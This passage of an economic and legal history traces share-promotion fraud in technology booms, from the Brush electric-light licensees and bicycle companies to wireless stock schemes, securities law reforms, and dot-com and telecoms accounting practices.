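Electric light worked, and Charles Brush's arc lamps had already lit the centre of Cleveland. In 1880 the Anglo-American Brush company bought the rights to his system outside North America. It then sold licences for particular regions and countries to other companies, most of which raised their money from the public.

*The False Start*, a history of British electrification in the 1880s, calculates that 39 electrical ventures raised £2.2 million in cash in 1882. Anglo-American Brush and its sixteen licensees raised 49% of that. *Electric Lighting*, a report by the New Zealand Herald's London correspondent, described investors rushing into any scheme that could show "a spark of electricity", and £4 shares selling for £39.

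Selling licences made Anglo-American Brush, the parent company, look better than it was. If a new company raises £50,000 from the public to light a county and pays £30,000 of it for the licence, Anglo-American Brush can count the £30,000 as profit at once, before the new company has lit a street. The profit pushes up its share price, which makes the next licence easier to sell. But Anglo-American Brush can sell the licence for each county only once, and the new company has £20,000 left for generators, lamps and wages.

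In August 1882 the directors paid out all the licence money as a special dividend of 100%, along with a bonus to themselves based on the dividend. They had told shareholders that the company still had plenty of cash, but the reserve consisted of shares in the licensees, counted at face value. In December the directors called up money from shareholders to repay undisclosed bank loans. The founders and their allies had given themselves fully paid shares, so they owed nothing.

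Arnold White wrote to Thomas Edison on 20 July 1882 that shares of the Brush subsidiaries were "wholly unsaleable". White was writing on behalf of a competitor and probably exaggerated. Shares in the best licensee, run by the engineer Robert Hammond, had reached £12 in June and still sold for £3 at the end of the year. But by the end of 1885 all but one of the licensees had gone into liquidation, and their shareholders got back less than a tenth of their money.

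The licensees' prospectuses also contained a false promise of exclusive rights to an incandescent lamp invented by St George Lane-Fox, who had sold those rights to another company a year earlier. When three licensees demanded their money back, Anglo-American Brush kept it, arguing that the mistake had made no material difference because the other company was dormant.

Misconduct did more damage in the electric light boom than in the railway boom, where high costs and low traffic would have ruined many investors anyway. *Shorting the Future* (2020), a study of electrical share prices, attributes the industry's poor start to self-serving decisions by the managers of its leading company, not to regulation or competition from gas. That may be too strong, since *The False Start* finds that the Electric Lighting Act of 1882, which let local authorities buy out private suppliers cheaply after 21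 years, discouraged some investment. But investors clearly remembered what had happened. When Anglo-American Brush offered 5,000 new shares in 1887, they bought only 1,354.

### Honest belief and reasonable grounds

The tramway company in *Derry v Peek* issued its prospectus a few months after the Brush shares collapsed. The directors claimed the right to use steam power because they assumed the Board of Trade's consent was a formality. Sir Henry Peek lost at trial but won in the Court of Appeal, which held that a person commits deceit by making a false statement without reasonable grounds for believing it. In 1889 the House of Lords reversed that decision, holding that a person who honestly believes a false statement does not commit deceit by making it.

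There is a good argument for the Lords' rule. A finding of fraud can ruin someone, and a court that asks what a sensible director would have believed is judging competence rather than honesty. In a new industry, an honest promoter can fail that test. Many sensible people thought the telephone absurd, and a promoter who believed in it against their advice was not being dishonest.

The rule also did not protect lies about future plans. In *Edgington v Fitzmaurice* (1885), directors borrowed money from the public, saying they would alter their buildings and buy horses and vans, but they meant to pay off debts. Lord Justice Bowen remarked that the state of a man's mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion", and the Court of Appeal held the directors liable for deceit.

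The Lords' rule is flawed because belief is hard to disprove and directors have little reason to check their claims. Peek could not easily have investigated the company's legal powers before buying shares, while the directors only had to read their own Act. It makes sense to make careless people pay for losses they could have prevented so easily.

Parliament adopted this reasoning in the Directors Liability Act 1890. If a prospectus contained an untrue statement, the company's directors and promoters had to compensate people who had relied on the prospectus when subscribing for shares. Subscribers no longer had to prove anything about a director's state of mind. To escape liability, a director had to prove that he had believed the statement and had reasonable grounds for doing so. Directors could rely on an engineer's or accountant's report if they quoted it fairly, unless they had no reasonable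 ground to think the expert competent.

Peek would probably have won under the Act, since the Court of Appeal had found the directors' grounds inadequate. A British director who printed praise from five men who had not attended the sugar demonstration would also have struggled to defend himself. But the Act protected only people who subscribed for new shares, not those who bought them later on the stock market. It also did little to make promoters disclose their profits.

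### Hooley and the bicycle companies

Ernest Terah Hooley, a former lace manufacturer from Nottinghamshire, made his money by buying companies and selling them to the public at much higher prices. His biggest deal was in bicycle tyres. Air-filled tyres had made cycling comfortable, and by 1896 British factories were producing about 750,000 bicycles a year.

That April Hooley and his associates bought the Pneumatic Tyre Company for £3 million, ten times the face value of its shares. They added some patents from smaller firms and in May sold the result to the public as the Dunlop company for £5 million. Quinn (2016), in *Technological Revolutions and Speculative Finance*, found that £4.26 million of Dunlop's £5.24 million in assets consisted of things like patents, trademarks and goodwill (the value of a firm's reputation). These assets were hard to value. The buyers overpaid, but the tyres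 were excellent and Dunlop became the most notable long-term success of the boom.

At almost the same time, another tyre company, Beeston, announced a dividend of 100%. Quinn thinks it likely that Hooley paid this out of his own pocket to raise the share price. The two announcements set off a rush into cycle shares, and the *Financial Times* said the market had "gone mad". A dividend was much easier to fake than a tyre, which any cyclist could have tested.

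Hooley also bought respectability. His prospectuses listed aristocrats as directors, and he later told the bankruptcy court that he had paid Earl De La Warr £25,000 in connection with the Dunlop board. Investors who saw the earl's name would naturally assume he had looked into the business and chosen to join it. Critics called such directors "guinea pigs", after the guinea they traditionally received for attending a meeting. The Fellow of the Royal Society who advertised for railway committee seats in 1845 had sold much the same service for far less.

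*Wheeler-Dealers* (Quinn and Turner, 2020) counts nearly 700 cycle companies floated between 1895 and 1897. The magazine *Money* reported in June 1896 that most people selling their firms to these companies insisted on cash instead of shares, "showing the faith these gentlemen have in their own concerns". An index of cycle share prices rose by 184% between January and May 1896, and from March 1897 it fell by 73% in less than two years.

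Quinn traced 134 cycle, tube and tyre companies whose shares had traded during the boom, and 113 of them (84%) no longer existed in their original form by 1910. Some had merged during the boom at a good profit to their shareholders, but bankruptcy was the most common ending and usually cost subscribers most of their money. Even the 21 survivors traded at an average of 42% of face value in December 1903. Hundreds of other new companies never had a quoted share price and probably did no better.

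American competition and a change in fashion hurt honest and dishonest firms alike. Buyers benefited, as the price of a new bicycle fell from over £20 in the early 1890s to less than £5 in the early 1900s.

The share registers are better evidence of what insiders thought. *Who Wins and Loses in a Bubble* (Quinn and Turner, 2025) compares the shareholders of 25 cycle companies before and after prices peaked. Directors' average holding in their own companies fell from 25.6% of the shares to 20.1%, while directors of 11 other new companies, used as a control group, increased theirs. Gentlemen, meaning men rich enough not to need an occupation, rose from 15.6% of shareholders to 31%. Those who lived near a stock exchange traded especially actively and were especially likely to end up with worthless shares. The pattern suggests that directors knew more than they were telling, although selling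 shares near a peak is not in itself fraud.

### The Companies Act 1900

Hooley went bankrupt in 1898, and at his public examination, which newspaper readers followed for weeks, he named the people he had paid. In 1895 a government committee had recommended stricter rules for prospectuses, and the scandal helped get them through Parliament.

The Companies Act 1900 required companies to disclose specific facts in a prospectus, whereas the 1890 Act had dealt with false statements. A prospectus had to name the sellers of any property the company was buying and give the price paid to each, including any middleman. Buyers of Dunlop shares would have seen the £3 million and the £5 million side by side. The prospectus also had to state how much the promoter was getting and any payment to a director for joining the board, so a company could still pay an earl for the use of his name but could not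 hide the fee. Promoters had often evaded an older disclosure rule by making subscribers waive it in the small print, and the new Act made such waivers void.

Under the law, directors also had to agree in writing to take and pay for any shares their company required them to own. This was aimed at arrangements like the one in the tram case, where a contractor had supplied the directors' shares. A company could not issue shares to the public until it had received applications for a stated minimum, so promoters could no longer take the money from a failed issue and carry on. Every company also had to have an annual audit by someone other than its directors or officers.

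These rules depended on investors reading the prospectus, and the figures could not have helped anyone judge what went on in a sealed room in Brooklyn. Companies could also avoid the rules simply by selling shares without a prospectus. Parliament closed that gap only in 1907, when it required such companies to file a similar statement with the registrar before issuing shares.

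## Wireless, radio and electronics shares in the United States, 1900–1964

In 1900 no US federal law required a prospectus, so American promoters could keep secret what they had paid for a business and what they would get for selling it. Britain's Companies Act of that year made promoters publish both figures. Over the next ten years, American promoters sold millions of dollars' worth of shares in companies working on wireless telegraphy, which carried Morse code by radio waves instead of along a wire. Guglielmo Marconi had demonstrated it in the 1890s, and by 1907 nearly every large liner leaving New York had a set. The technology worked, but hardly any of the companies made a profit.

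### Selling the shares

In the autumn of 1901 Lafayette Pike, a promoter from Connecticut, bought full-page advertisements in New York newspapers for Federal Wireless. The company held the rights to half-forgotten patents in eleven eastern states. A parent company in Philadelphia had divided the country among nine such companies and taken a large block of shares in each, much as Anglo-American Brush had done with electric light. Pike offered Federal Wireless shares at 40 cents, then 60 cents, then a dollar.

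Pike had promoted oil companies by promising monthly dividends, but he promised none for wireless. Fayant (1907), in *Fools and Their Money*, a series of exposés for *Success Magazine*, explains that the company could not earn a dividend and that paying one anyway would probably have got Pike caught. Pike instead advertised that Bell Telephone shares had once found no buyers at 50 cents and were now worth $4,000. Bell's shares had actually cost far more than 50 cents, but they had made early shareholders rich, and nobody could prove that wireless shares would not do the same.

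Pike's promised service between New York and Philadelphia never opened. The shares went through several mergers and exchanges, and Fayant calculated that $50 paid to Pike in January 1902 had become, by October 1906, a certificate that brokers would sell for 85 cents. Fayant also traced 150 companies that had advertised shares in the Sunday *New York Herald* during fourteen months of 1901 and 1902. Only one was paying dividends, and 104 were defunct. Many were mines and oil companies, and firms with rich backers had no need to advertise in the *Herald*, so the count is a better guide to newspaper promotions than to new companies in general.

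American De Forest Wireless absorbed Pike's shares. Its inventor, Lee de Forest, had a doctorate from Yale, and the US Navy bought his equipment. Its president, Abraham White, had spent 44 cents on stamps in 1896 to mail bids for government bonds he could not afford. After winning, he found a lender and made $100,000.

Abraham White used wireless stations to promote share sales. Fayant heard that he spent $3,000 on one in Atlanta, where investors were showing interest, and sold about $50,000 of shares there. The station had no other station to exchange messages with, and a supplier later seized it for an unpaid bill. Howeth (1963), in *The Early Radio Industry and the United States Navy*, concludes that White's company built its 39 shore stations, more than any rival had, to sell shares rather than to send messages. An engineer inspecting the Atlanta station would have found real equipment.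 The deception was about demand, so a buyer had to ask how many paid messages the station handled to discover it.

The company also sought publicity through the newspapers. Its press agent suggested suing the Marconi company for $1 million, and little was heard of the suit after the papers reported it. In April 1906 the company advertised that its station near New York had sent an 800-word message to de Forest in Ireland. Fayant hinted that de Forest had carried the text across in his pocket, and a year later the company was still not offering a transatlantic service. An early prospectus had forecast income of $5 million a year, $4 million of it from messages across the oceans.

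The company also set its own share price. In late 1906 its St Louis office quoted Fayant $7.50 a share and its New York office $6, while independent brokers offered the same shares for less than a dollar. Fayant bought ten for 30 cents each. Agents in the West took orders at $4 a share and filled them in New York for a few cents a share. When Fayant asked about the difference, the company blamed "cut-rate brokers" and "weak stockholders".

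A company promoted with this kind of sales pitch could still succeed. Jensen (2022), in *The Great Voice*, recalls a salesman for a Californian wireless firm who banged the table and promised to let people in on the ground floor of something bigger than Bell. Jensen and his colleagues used to mimic him, but the firm later succeeded, and Jensen doubts that anyone who kept the shares lost money.

### United Wireless

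In November 1906 Abraham White announced the United Wireless Telegraph Company, which he said would combine the De Forest and Marconi businesses. The Marconi companies angrily denied this, and a banker and a stockbroker he had named as directors withdrew within a day. The next year Christopher Columbus Wilson, who had managed sales in the West, pushed White out and became president.

To deal with the cheap shares in New York, United Wireless stopped outsiders from reselling. Holders of old De Forest shares could exchange them for United shares only if they left the new ones with a bank or trust company for two years. Later buyers received certificates stamped as not transferable until February 1911. Meanwhile a committee of the company's officers raised the official price from $12.50 to $15, then $25, and eventually $50. *Government Raids United Wireless* (New York Times, 1910) reported Post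 Office inspectors' findings that the committee added $5 a share whenever the company signed up a new ship or shipping line, although the ship business was losing money.

Suppose a farmer bought 100 shares at $15, and the next circular gave the price as $25. He seemed to have made $1,000, and he could not check because he was not allowed to offer the shares to anyone. He was more likely to buy another 100 than to complain. The officers were free to sell their own shares, and they sold heavily while telling buyers that they were keeping those shares and that the buyers' money was going into the company.

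United Wireless's accounts made its rising share price look reasonable. The company reported a surplus of $6.9 million at the end of 1909, although it had not covered its running costs the year before. The Seattle Daily Times (1910) found that a "net gain" of $5 million in one year was only an increase in the value the promoters put on their own patents. The chief inspector estimated the company's real assets at about $400,000. The company had about 28,000 shareholders, mostly in the West.

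Wilson could also be charming. In April 1910 he told the directors he would give the company 400,000 of his own shares. One director, a clergyman, proposed a resolution of thanks, and the company mailed a handsomely lettered copy to every shareholder.

### Convictions for mail fraud

The federal government had no securities law to use against Wilson, but it could use the law against mail fraud. A lawyer acting for several shareholders complained to the postal inspectors, who raided the company's Broadway offices on 15 June 1910 after more than a year of investigation. In May 1911 a jury convicted Wilson and four colleagues. The judge sentenced Wilson to three years and the others to one or two, according to the New York Times' *Five Wireless Men Are Found Guilty* (1911). The prosecutor said a stranger had offered one juror any sum "within five figures" to block the verdict.

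Wilson's lawyers argued on appeal that the mail-fraud law did not cover "plain, blunt, customary misstatements", in effect a puffery defense. In *Wilson v. United States* (1911), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit rejected this argument and held that the law covered false promises about the future as well as false statements about the present. Wilson also claimed that selling his own shares had harmed nobody because he had lent the money to the company. The judges replied that a company is better off with $100,000 from selling shares than with $100,000 borrowed from its officers.

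The defence finally argued that prosecutors had not shown that the shares were worth less than people had paid. The court held that they did not have to. Without that rule, a promoter in a new technology could lie freely and challenge the government to prove a loss, because nobody could say what a company that owned little except patents was worth.

The verdict came almost four years after Fayant's articles. The radio historian Thomas White, in *Early Radio Industry Development (1897-1914)*, cites a contemporary estimate that United's shareholders got back perhaps a tenth of their money. Wilson died in prison in 1912, and the Marconi company took over what was left of the business. Federal prosecutors had also brought a case against Continental Wireless, and the Wall Street Journal (1913) reported in January that three of its promoters had been sentenced to two to five years in prison.

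### Lee de Forest on trial

Abraham White forced de Forest out in 1906, paying him $500 for everything except his pending patents on the Audion, a vacuum tube with a small wire grid. It could detect radio signals and, in improved form, amplify them. De Forest and new partners formed the Radio Telephone Company in 1907 to send speech by radio. The Navy bought more than twenty of its sets for a voyage around the world, and the share price rose to $30 on the news.

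Police arrested de Forest in March 1912, and he went on trial in New York in November 1913 with several associates. The indictment treated the Audion as worthless. *History of Radio to 1926* (Archer, 1938) quotes a prosecutor who told the court that de Forest had signed "absurd and deliberately misleading statements" that speech would cross the Atlantic before many years. In 1915 the telephone company AT&T transmitted speech from a Navy station in Virginia to the Eiffel Tower, using vacuum tubes that its engineers had developed from the Audion.

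The prosecutors, usually portrayed as foolish, were certainly wrong about the Audion. But Thomas White suspects that de Forest, who repeated the quotation in his autobiography, had tidied it up. Their complaint was probably that he had been announcing a transatlantic link as imminent for years. In August 1908 a newspaper printed his "definite promise" of a New York to Paris link within a year. That summer he had tested his equipment from the Eiffel Tower and found a dependable range of about 25 miles, with one report of reception 500 miles away. In May 1910 he was still predicting the link "within a short time".

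He correctly forecast that speech would one day cross the Atlantic, but his company's equipment could not reach anything like that far, so his promises that it was about to send speech across were false. AT&T's success in 1915 did not make them true. Under the test in *Derry v Peek*, however, false promises were not fraudulent if he honestly believed them, and the jury may well have thought that he did.

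Most of the government's case concerned the state of the business rather than forecasts. According to the New York Times' *Jury Told of Fraud in Radio Telephone* (1913), the prosecutor said that the Navy had found the sets useless and dropped them, but the defendants went on describing a flourishing business. They paid dividends of 12% out of the money from selling shares, as George Hudson had done. The selling agency charged up to $30 for a share and passed on $5. The Atlanta Constitution's *Lee De Forest Under Arrest* (1912) lists a charge that buyers were told the dividends came from net profits. Anyone could check that statement against the ledgers, whether or not radio would one day span the ocean.

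The jury acquitted de Forest on every count but one, on which it could not agree, and the government did not retry him. The jury convicted some of his associates, three by Thomas White's count and two by Archer's. Howeth says de Forest escaped because he had not known about his company's unlawful practices. Thomas White says he was not among the insiders draining off the money but ignored warnings, including his wife's. This fits an honest inventor who chose not to look into the company's finances. His name and real achievements still helped his partners sell the shares.

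### Blue-sky laws

In March 1911, two months before the United Wireless verdict, Kansas passed a law meant to stop the sale of bad shares. A company that wanted to sell shares in the state had to send its business plan and accounts to the bank commissioner, Joseph Dolley, and get a permit. Dolley could refuse if he thought the terms were unfair to investors or the company did not promise a fair return. Lawyers call this merit review, because the official judges whether the shares are a reasonable investment as well as whether the company has told the truth.

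People called such laws "blue-sky laws", after promoters who would sell shares in the blue sky. The Supreme Court upheld them in 1917, and by 1931 every state except Nevada had one. Many were milder than the Kansas law, and some did no more than let officials act against fraud or make dealers take out a licence.

Merit review could have stopped United Wireless. Dolley could have asked for its income from ships and seen that it was losing money, and he probably would not have accepted certificates that only insiders could resell. But by his own account he had approved fewer than 100 of some 1,400 or 1,500 applications, and it is hard to believe that more than nine in ten of the companies were unfit to sell shares.

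That doubt is one reason the law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller argued in *Origin of the Blue Sky Laws* (1991) that the laws protected bankers as much as investors. Small country banks depended on local savings, and they lost the same deposit whether a farmer sent $500 to a promoter in New York or spent it on good railway bonds. The Kansas law exempted bank shares and put a bank regulator in charge. Small banks tended to support such laws, and the investment bankers who sold securities fought them.

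Paul Mahoney, another law professor, tested the competing accounts in *The Origins of the Blue-Sky Laws* (2003) by comparing when states acted and how strict their laws were. The strength of small banks and the strength of the Progressive movement, which wanted tighter control of business, both helped to explain the pattern. This combined explanation seems more convincing than either account alone. United Wireless had defrauded thousands of western savers, which created a genuine demand for protection, while small banks had their own reasons for wanting the strictest laws. Both groups had an interest in stopping fraud, but their interests differed over risky but honest companies.

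Merit review could also help honest companies. Ashwini Agrawal (2013) compared companies before and after their states passed blue-sky laws and found that afterwards they issued more shares, paid higher dividends and grew. Savers may be more willing to buy shares when they think someone has removed the worst offers.

Officials who try to keep bad companies from selling shares can also block promising ones that look like them. In 1980 Massachusetts officials kept the state's small investors out of Apple Computer's first public share sale because they thought the price too high. In the 1920s De Forest was selling shares in Phonofilm, his system for putting sound on film, in New York, where the attorney general's office could halt share sales it suspected of being fraudulent. De Forest (1950) recalls in *Father of Radio* that a deputy attorney general seized the books, stopped the sale and questioned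 his patents, although talking pictures were about to take over the cinema. This is only De Forest's account, and he had a grudge. An official who had read about the wireless trials would understandably have been suspicious.

The larger weakness was that a state could punish a salesman who came to the door but had little power over one who sold by mail from elsewhere. By 1915 the investment bankers' association was advising its members that they could ignore the state laws by selling across state lines through the mail.

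### The federal choice, 1933–34

Radio broadcasting began in earnest in 1920, and this time the business grew as fast as investors' excitement. Shares in the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), which had absorbed the American Marconi company, rose about fivefold in 1928, although RCA had never paid a dividend on its ordinary shares. In March 1929 a group of wealthy traders pooled their money, traded RCA shares among themselves and with others to create the appearance of heavy demand, and made nearly $5 million in about a week. Aviation shares also soared after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic in 1927. Some investors reportedly bought shares in Seaboard Air Line, a railway, because they mistook it for an aviation company.

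After the crash, a committee of the House of Representatives estimated that Americans had bought $50 billion of new securities in the decade after the First World War, and that half had proved worthless. The second figure is not a measure of fraud, because the Depression had ruined many honest companies, but it made a federal law almost certain.

An early draft of the Securities Act of 1933 would have applied merit review nationwide by letting federal officials cancel an issue if they thought the business was not based on sound principles. President Franklin Roosevelt did not want the government to appear to vouch for any investment. The drafters who took over, led by the law professor James Landis, worked from the British Companies Acts. The final Act made a company file detailed facts about its business, its accounts, its promoters' profits and how it would use the money, and then wait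 before selling. Officials had to allow the sale if the facts were complete and true, even if the company was bad.

There were good reasons to choose disclosure. Merit review would have required a few officials in Washington to decide which new technologies would work, and the prosecutors who dismissed the Audion had shown how badly officials could judge that. Promoters could also have used official approval to sell shares, as they had used the phrase "provisionally registered" in the 1840s. The Act made it illegal to tell buyers that the government had approved an issue. The states kept their own laws, so a state such as Kansas could still refuse an issue that met the federal requirements.

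The Act also adopted the idea behind Britain's Directors Liability Act of 1890, letting buyers sue over a material falsehood in the filing without proving intent to deceive. Directors, underwriters and the accountants who had certified the figures now risked their own money unless they could show that they had investigated with reasonable care. The company had no such defence.

The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 regulated the trading of shares after their first sale to the public. It required companies listed on a stock exchange to publish regular audited accounts, and it banned the sort of trading pool that had pushed up RCA's share price. It also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforced both this law and the Securities Act of 1933. Companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges, through dealers who quoted prices by telephone, largely did not have to keep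 reporting.

### Whether disclosure worked

In *Public Regulation of the Securities Markets* (1964), the economist George Stigler examined whether investors had gained anything from SEC regulation. He compared sizeable new issues by industrial companies in the 1920s with those sold between 1949 and 1955, measuring each against the whole market so that a general boom or slump would not distort the result. In both periods the average new share fell about a fifth behind the market in its first year. After five years the shares from the 1920s were roughly 40% behind and the later ones roughly 30%. Stigler thought this difference was too weak to credit to the SEC.

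Irwin Friend and Edward Herman replied that Stigler had made errors in the data, and that the corrected figures favoured the later period. Even without errors, a comparison between decades that far apart cannot isolate the effect of one law. Stigler found that results varied much less after the war, with fewer disasters and fewer spectacular successes. Better information could produce that pattern, but so could a law that discouraged risky companies from selling shares to the public.

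George Benston's *Required Disclosure and the Stock Market* (1973) compared New York Stock Exchange companies that already published their sales figures before the 1934 Act, about 62% of those he studied, with the 38% that did not. If compulsory disclosure gave investors valuable news, the second group's shares should have reacted when the law forced those companies to start publishing. Benston found no such difference between the two groups. He also found little evidence of fraudulent accounts among these companies before the Act, and 94% of them already had outside auditors in 1934.

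His result is strong evidence about large companies on the country's best exchange, but weak evidence about others, such as United Wireless, which never traded there. The exchange had its own listing rules, and a company with auditors and a reputation to protect had reasons to publish honest figures before Congress required them.

Carol Simon (1989), in *The Effect of the 1933 Securities Act on Investor Information and the Performance of New Issues*, separated shares by where they traded. New issues on the New York exchange gave buyers a fair return both before and after the Act. Before the Act, buyers of shares in companies new to the market that traded elsewhere lagged the market by roughly half over five years. After the Act, buyers of such shares did not suffer these losses. The spread of returns narrowed for every group, consistent with Stigler's finding.

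Simon's numbers explain much of the disagreement. The Act added little where buyers already had good gatekeepers, and it seems to have helped a lot where they did not. Her before-and-after comparison spans the Great Depression, so nobody can be sure how much of the improvement came from the Act. But the Depression affected all companies, so it does not easily explain why only the obscure ones changed.

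### Electronics, 1959–62

The transistor and the space race set off the next boom. Between 1959 and 1962, small companies sold shares to the public faster than at any time since the 1920s, and a name ending in "-tron" or "-onics" helped sell them, as ".com" would later. Burton Malkiel describes the boom in *A Random Walk Down Wall Street*. A firm that sold phonograph records door to door renamed itself Space-Tone before issuing shares at $2, and they reached $14 within weeks. The Geophysics Corporation of America sold shares at $14 in December 1960. They traded at $27 on the first day, reached $58 in 1961 and fell to $9 in 1962.

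These companies were subject to the disclosure laws. Many stated plainly in their prospectuses that they had no earnings and that their shares were highly risky, and people bought them anyway. Issues of up to $300,000 could use a shorter document with lighter checks. Most buyers bought after the first day's jump, when the price had little to do with the prospectus.

Congress ordered an inquiry in 1961, and the SEC published its *Special Study of Securities Markets* in 1963. It described how underwriters made new shares scarce by placing large parts of an issue with their own partners, relatives and favoured customers. In one case insiders received 87% of the issue. They could then sell to the public at the higher price that scarcity produced. The prospectus might be accurate, because the deception was about access to the shares. The underwriters of 1961 could limit supply simply by choosing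 the first buyers, whereas United Wireless had needed stamped certificates to keep its shares off the market.

The study also found that about a quarter of the companies whose shares traded outside the exchanges sent their shareholders no financial information. About nine in ten of the fraud cases the SEC reviewed involved companies with no duty to keep reporting.

The Securities Acts Amendments of 1964 extended regular reporting to companies traded outside the exchanges if they had more than $1 million in assets and at least 750 shareholders, a number that soon fell to 500. This gave economists a better test of mandatory disclosure than the 1930s had, because the rules changed for these companies but not for similar ones on the exchanges. Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that the shares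 most affected gained between 11.5% and 22.1% more than comparable listed shares from the time the law was proposed until it took effect. Some of that gain may have come at the expense of insiders, who could no longer keep so much to themselves. A company with fewer than 500 shareholders and no exchange listing could still, in most cases, keep its accounts private.

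## Internet and telecommunications companies, 1995–2003

By the mid-1990s nearly every sizeable publicly traded American company had to file audited accounts, and from 1996 anyone with an internet connection could read them free on the SEC's website. Investors in the internet boom therefore knew far more about the companies they bought than United Wireless shareholders had. The boom took off in August 1995, when shares in Netscape, which made a web browser, more than doubled on their first day of trading. The Nasdaq index, which included most of the new technology companies, rose about fivefold by March 2000 and then lost more than three-quarters of its value by October 2002. Much of the misrepresentation in those years was in the companies' accounts or in figures they quoted alongside them.

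### New names

A company could join the boom cheaply by changing its name. Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied 95 companies that took internet-style names between June 1998 and July 1999. Their shares had an average abnormal return of about 74% over the ten days around the announcement. An abnormal return is the part of a share's gain that movements in comparable shares do not explain, so a share that rises 80% while similar shares rise 6% has an abnormal return of 74%.

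Among companies that added ".com" to their names, those with hardly any internet business gained about as much as those with a lot, which makes it hard to argue that investors were responding to a real change of strategy. Many of the companies were tiny, though, and a few eager buyers can move the price of a rarely traded share. The gains showed no sign of fading, but the study covered months when the whole sector was still rising. Cooper, Rau and other colleagues reported in 2005 that, after the crash, companies that dropped ".com" from their names gained about 64% over sixty days.

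A new name is public and makes no specific claim, so a disappointed buyer would have had little to take to court.

### Doubling every 100 days

In April 1998 the US Commerce Department reported that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Odlyzko (2010) traced the source of this figure in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list for network engineers. The department had credited UUNET, an internet carrier owned by the telephone company WorldCom, and cited a paper by the software firm Inktomi, which in turn credited Mike O'Dell of UUNET. Others repeated the claim as "every three months". In late 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told analysts that this growth rate proved that American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

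*The size and growth rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 1998) estimated that Internet traffic was growing by about 100% a year. This was much faster than on any other network, but doubling every three months would have multiplied traffic sixteenfold in a year. Andrew Odlyzko, then at AT&T's research laboratory, later drew on this episode in his work on the Railway Mania.

Internet traffic was hard to measure. The government paid for the main American network and published data on its traffic until the end of 1994. The private carriers that took over did not publish theirs, and according to CAIDA, a research group that measures the internet, five years passed before good data emerged. Coffman and Odlyzko had to use evidence from networks that did publish. Traffic on the Swiss academic network's link to the United States, for example, grew 88% a year from 1996 to early 2001. When the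 operators tripled the capacity of this badly congested link in December 1998, traffic growth sped up only slightly and briefly, so the lack of capacity had evidently not held back much traffic.

Anyone could also have checked the claim with simple arithmetic. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that sixteenfold growth a year from the end of 1994 would have multiplied traffic almost 17 million times by the end of 2000. Even with 500 million people online, each would have been receiving about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night. Most had modems that could receive at most 28,000 bits a second, and used them for less than an hour a day. The claim was true briefly in 1995 and 1996, which is probably why people who remembered that period found it believable.

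*Technology manias* (Odlyzko, 2008) estimates that telecoms companies spent about $150 billion on the strength of such expectations, compared with $10–20 billion of real investment by the dot-coms. About $100 billion of the telecoms spending went into long-distance fibre that was mostly wasted. *Everyone’s wondering if, and when, the AI bubble will pop* (Smith, 2025) reports that companies laid more than 80 million miles of fibre, and that 85% to 95% of the fibre laid in the 1990s was still unused four years after the crash. That percentage exaggerates the waste, because digging the trench costs far more than the fibre, so it makes sense to lay spare strands while the trench is open. But the price of carrying data collapsed, and so did suppliers. Shares in Corning, the largest maker of fibre, fell from nearly $100 to about $1.

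The traffic claim was a misrepresentation, but most people who repeated it had probably heard it from a source they trusted, as the Commerce Department had. WorldCom's executives had less excuse because they could measure UUNET's traffic. Odlyzko points out that WorldCom was telling some audiences that its heavy network spending was over and others that the network would grow tenfold a year. Global Crossing, a rival carrier, spoke of only twofold growth, so an analyst who listened to both companies had reason to ask questions. The criminal cases that followed the crash were about accounting, and nobody went to prison over the traffic figures.

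### Gross revenue and barter

Suppose a travel website sells a $200 airline ticket, passes $180 to the airline and keeps $20. If it reports gross revenue, it shows sales of $200 and costs of $180. If it reports net revenue, it shows sales of $20. The profit is $20 either way, before rent and wages, so the method doesn't matter to investors who look at profit. But most internet companies had no profits, so analysts valued them as a multiple of sales. At ten times sales, the same ticket adds $2,000 to the website's value under gross reporting and $200 under net.

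Priceline, which let customers name a price for flights and hotel rooms, reported revenue of $152.2 million for the third quarter of 1999. *Presto Chango! Sales are Huge!* (Kahn, 2000), a *Fortune* investigation, found that it kept $18.2 million of this after paying the airlines and hotels. The shares were trading at about 23 times reported revenue and 214 times the part Priceline kept. Priceline argued that, unlike a travel agent on a fixed commission, it took on the risk of owning the ticket and set its own margin. The SEC accepted this argument. Both figures were in the company's filings, where any investor could compare them, so it is hard to call the practice a misrepresentation.

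Barter was harder for an outsider to see. If two websites each ran $1 million worth of the other's advertisements, each could record $1 million in sales and $1 million in advertising costs without any money changing hands. The value they recorded could be almost anything, since much of the space had never sold for cash. In October 1999 the Latin American web portal StarMedia announced quarterly revenue of $5.6 million, up 44%, but its press release did not mention that 26% of that revenue was barter. Some pairs of companies sent each other equal sums of cash, which made the sales look more genuine. Kahn cites an estimate that barter and these cash exchanges made up 15% of internet advertising revenue.

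*Determinants of Revenue Reporting Practices for Internet Firms* (Bowen, Davis and Rajgopal, 2002) examined which companies reported barter or grossed-up sales, among those whose business gave them the opportunity. Companies were more likely to do so if they were spending their cash quickly or if small investors discussed them a lot on the Motley Fool, a popular investing website. This suggests that managers were thinking about the share price at which they would next raise money. The practices were common among companies selling to consumers but less widespread overall than the press suggested. Companies that bartered also went on to form more marketing alliances, so some of these exchanges may have been a cheap way for two businesses to try working together.

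### Capacity swaps

Telecoms companies, which committed more fraud than the dot-coms, bartered on a larger scale. Suppose Network A owns a cable under the Atlantic and Network B owns one under the Pacific, and both have more capacity than customers. On the last day of the quarter, A sells B a 20-year right to use part of its cable for $100 million. B sells A a similar right for the same price, and each wires the other the money. A had spent $30 million building the capacity it sold, and B had spent $40 million.

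| First year, $ million | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Cash received from the other network | 100 | 100 |
| Cash paid to the other network | 100 | 100 |
| Sales recorded | 100 | 100 |
| Cost of the capacity sold | 30 | 40 |
| One year's share of the capacity bought | 5 | 5 |
| Profit recorded | 65 | 55 |

Each company counts its sale at once but treats its purchase as an investment and spreads the cost over 20 years. Neither has gained cash or customers. Over the 20 years, A will record a loss of $30 million on the exchange unless it finds someone who wants to send data across the Pacific. If the companies had instead recorded a trade of one cable for another, they would have shown no sales, and A would have listed its new capacity at $30 million, the cost of what it gave up.

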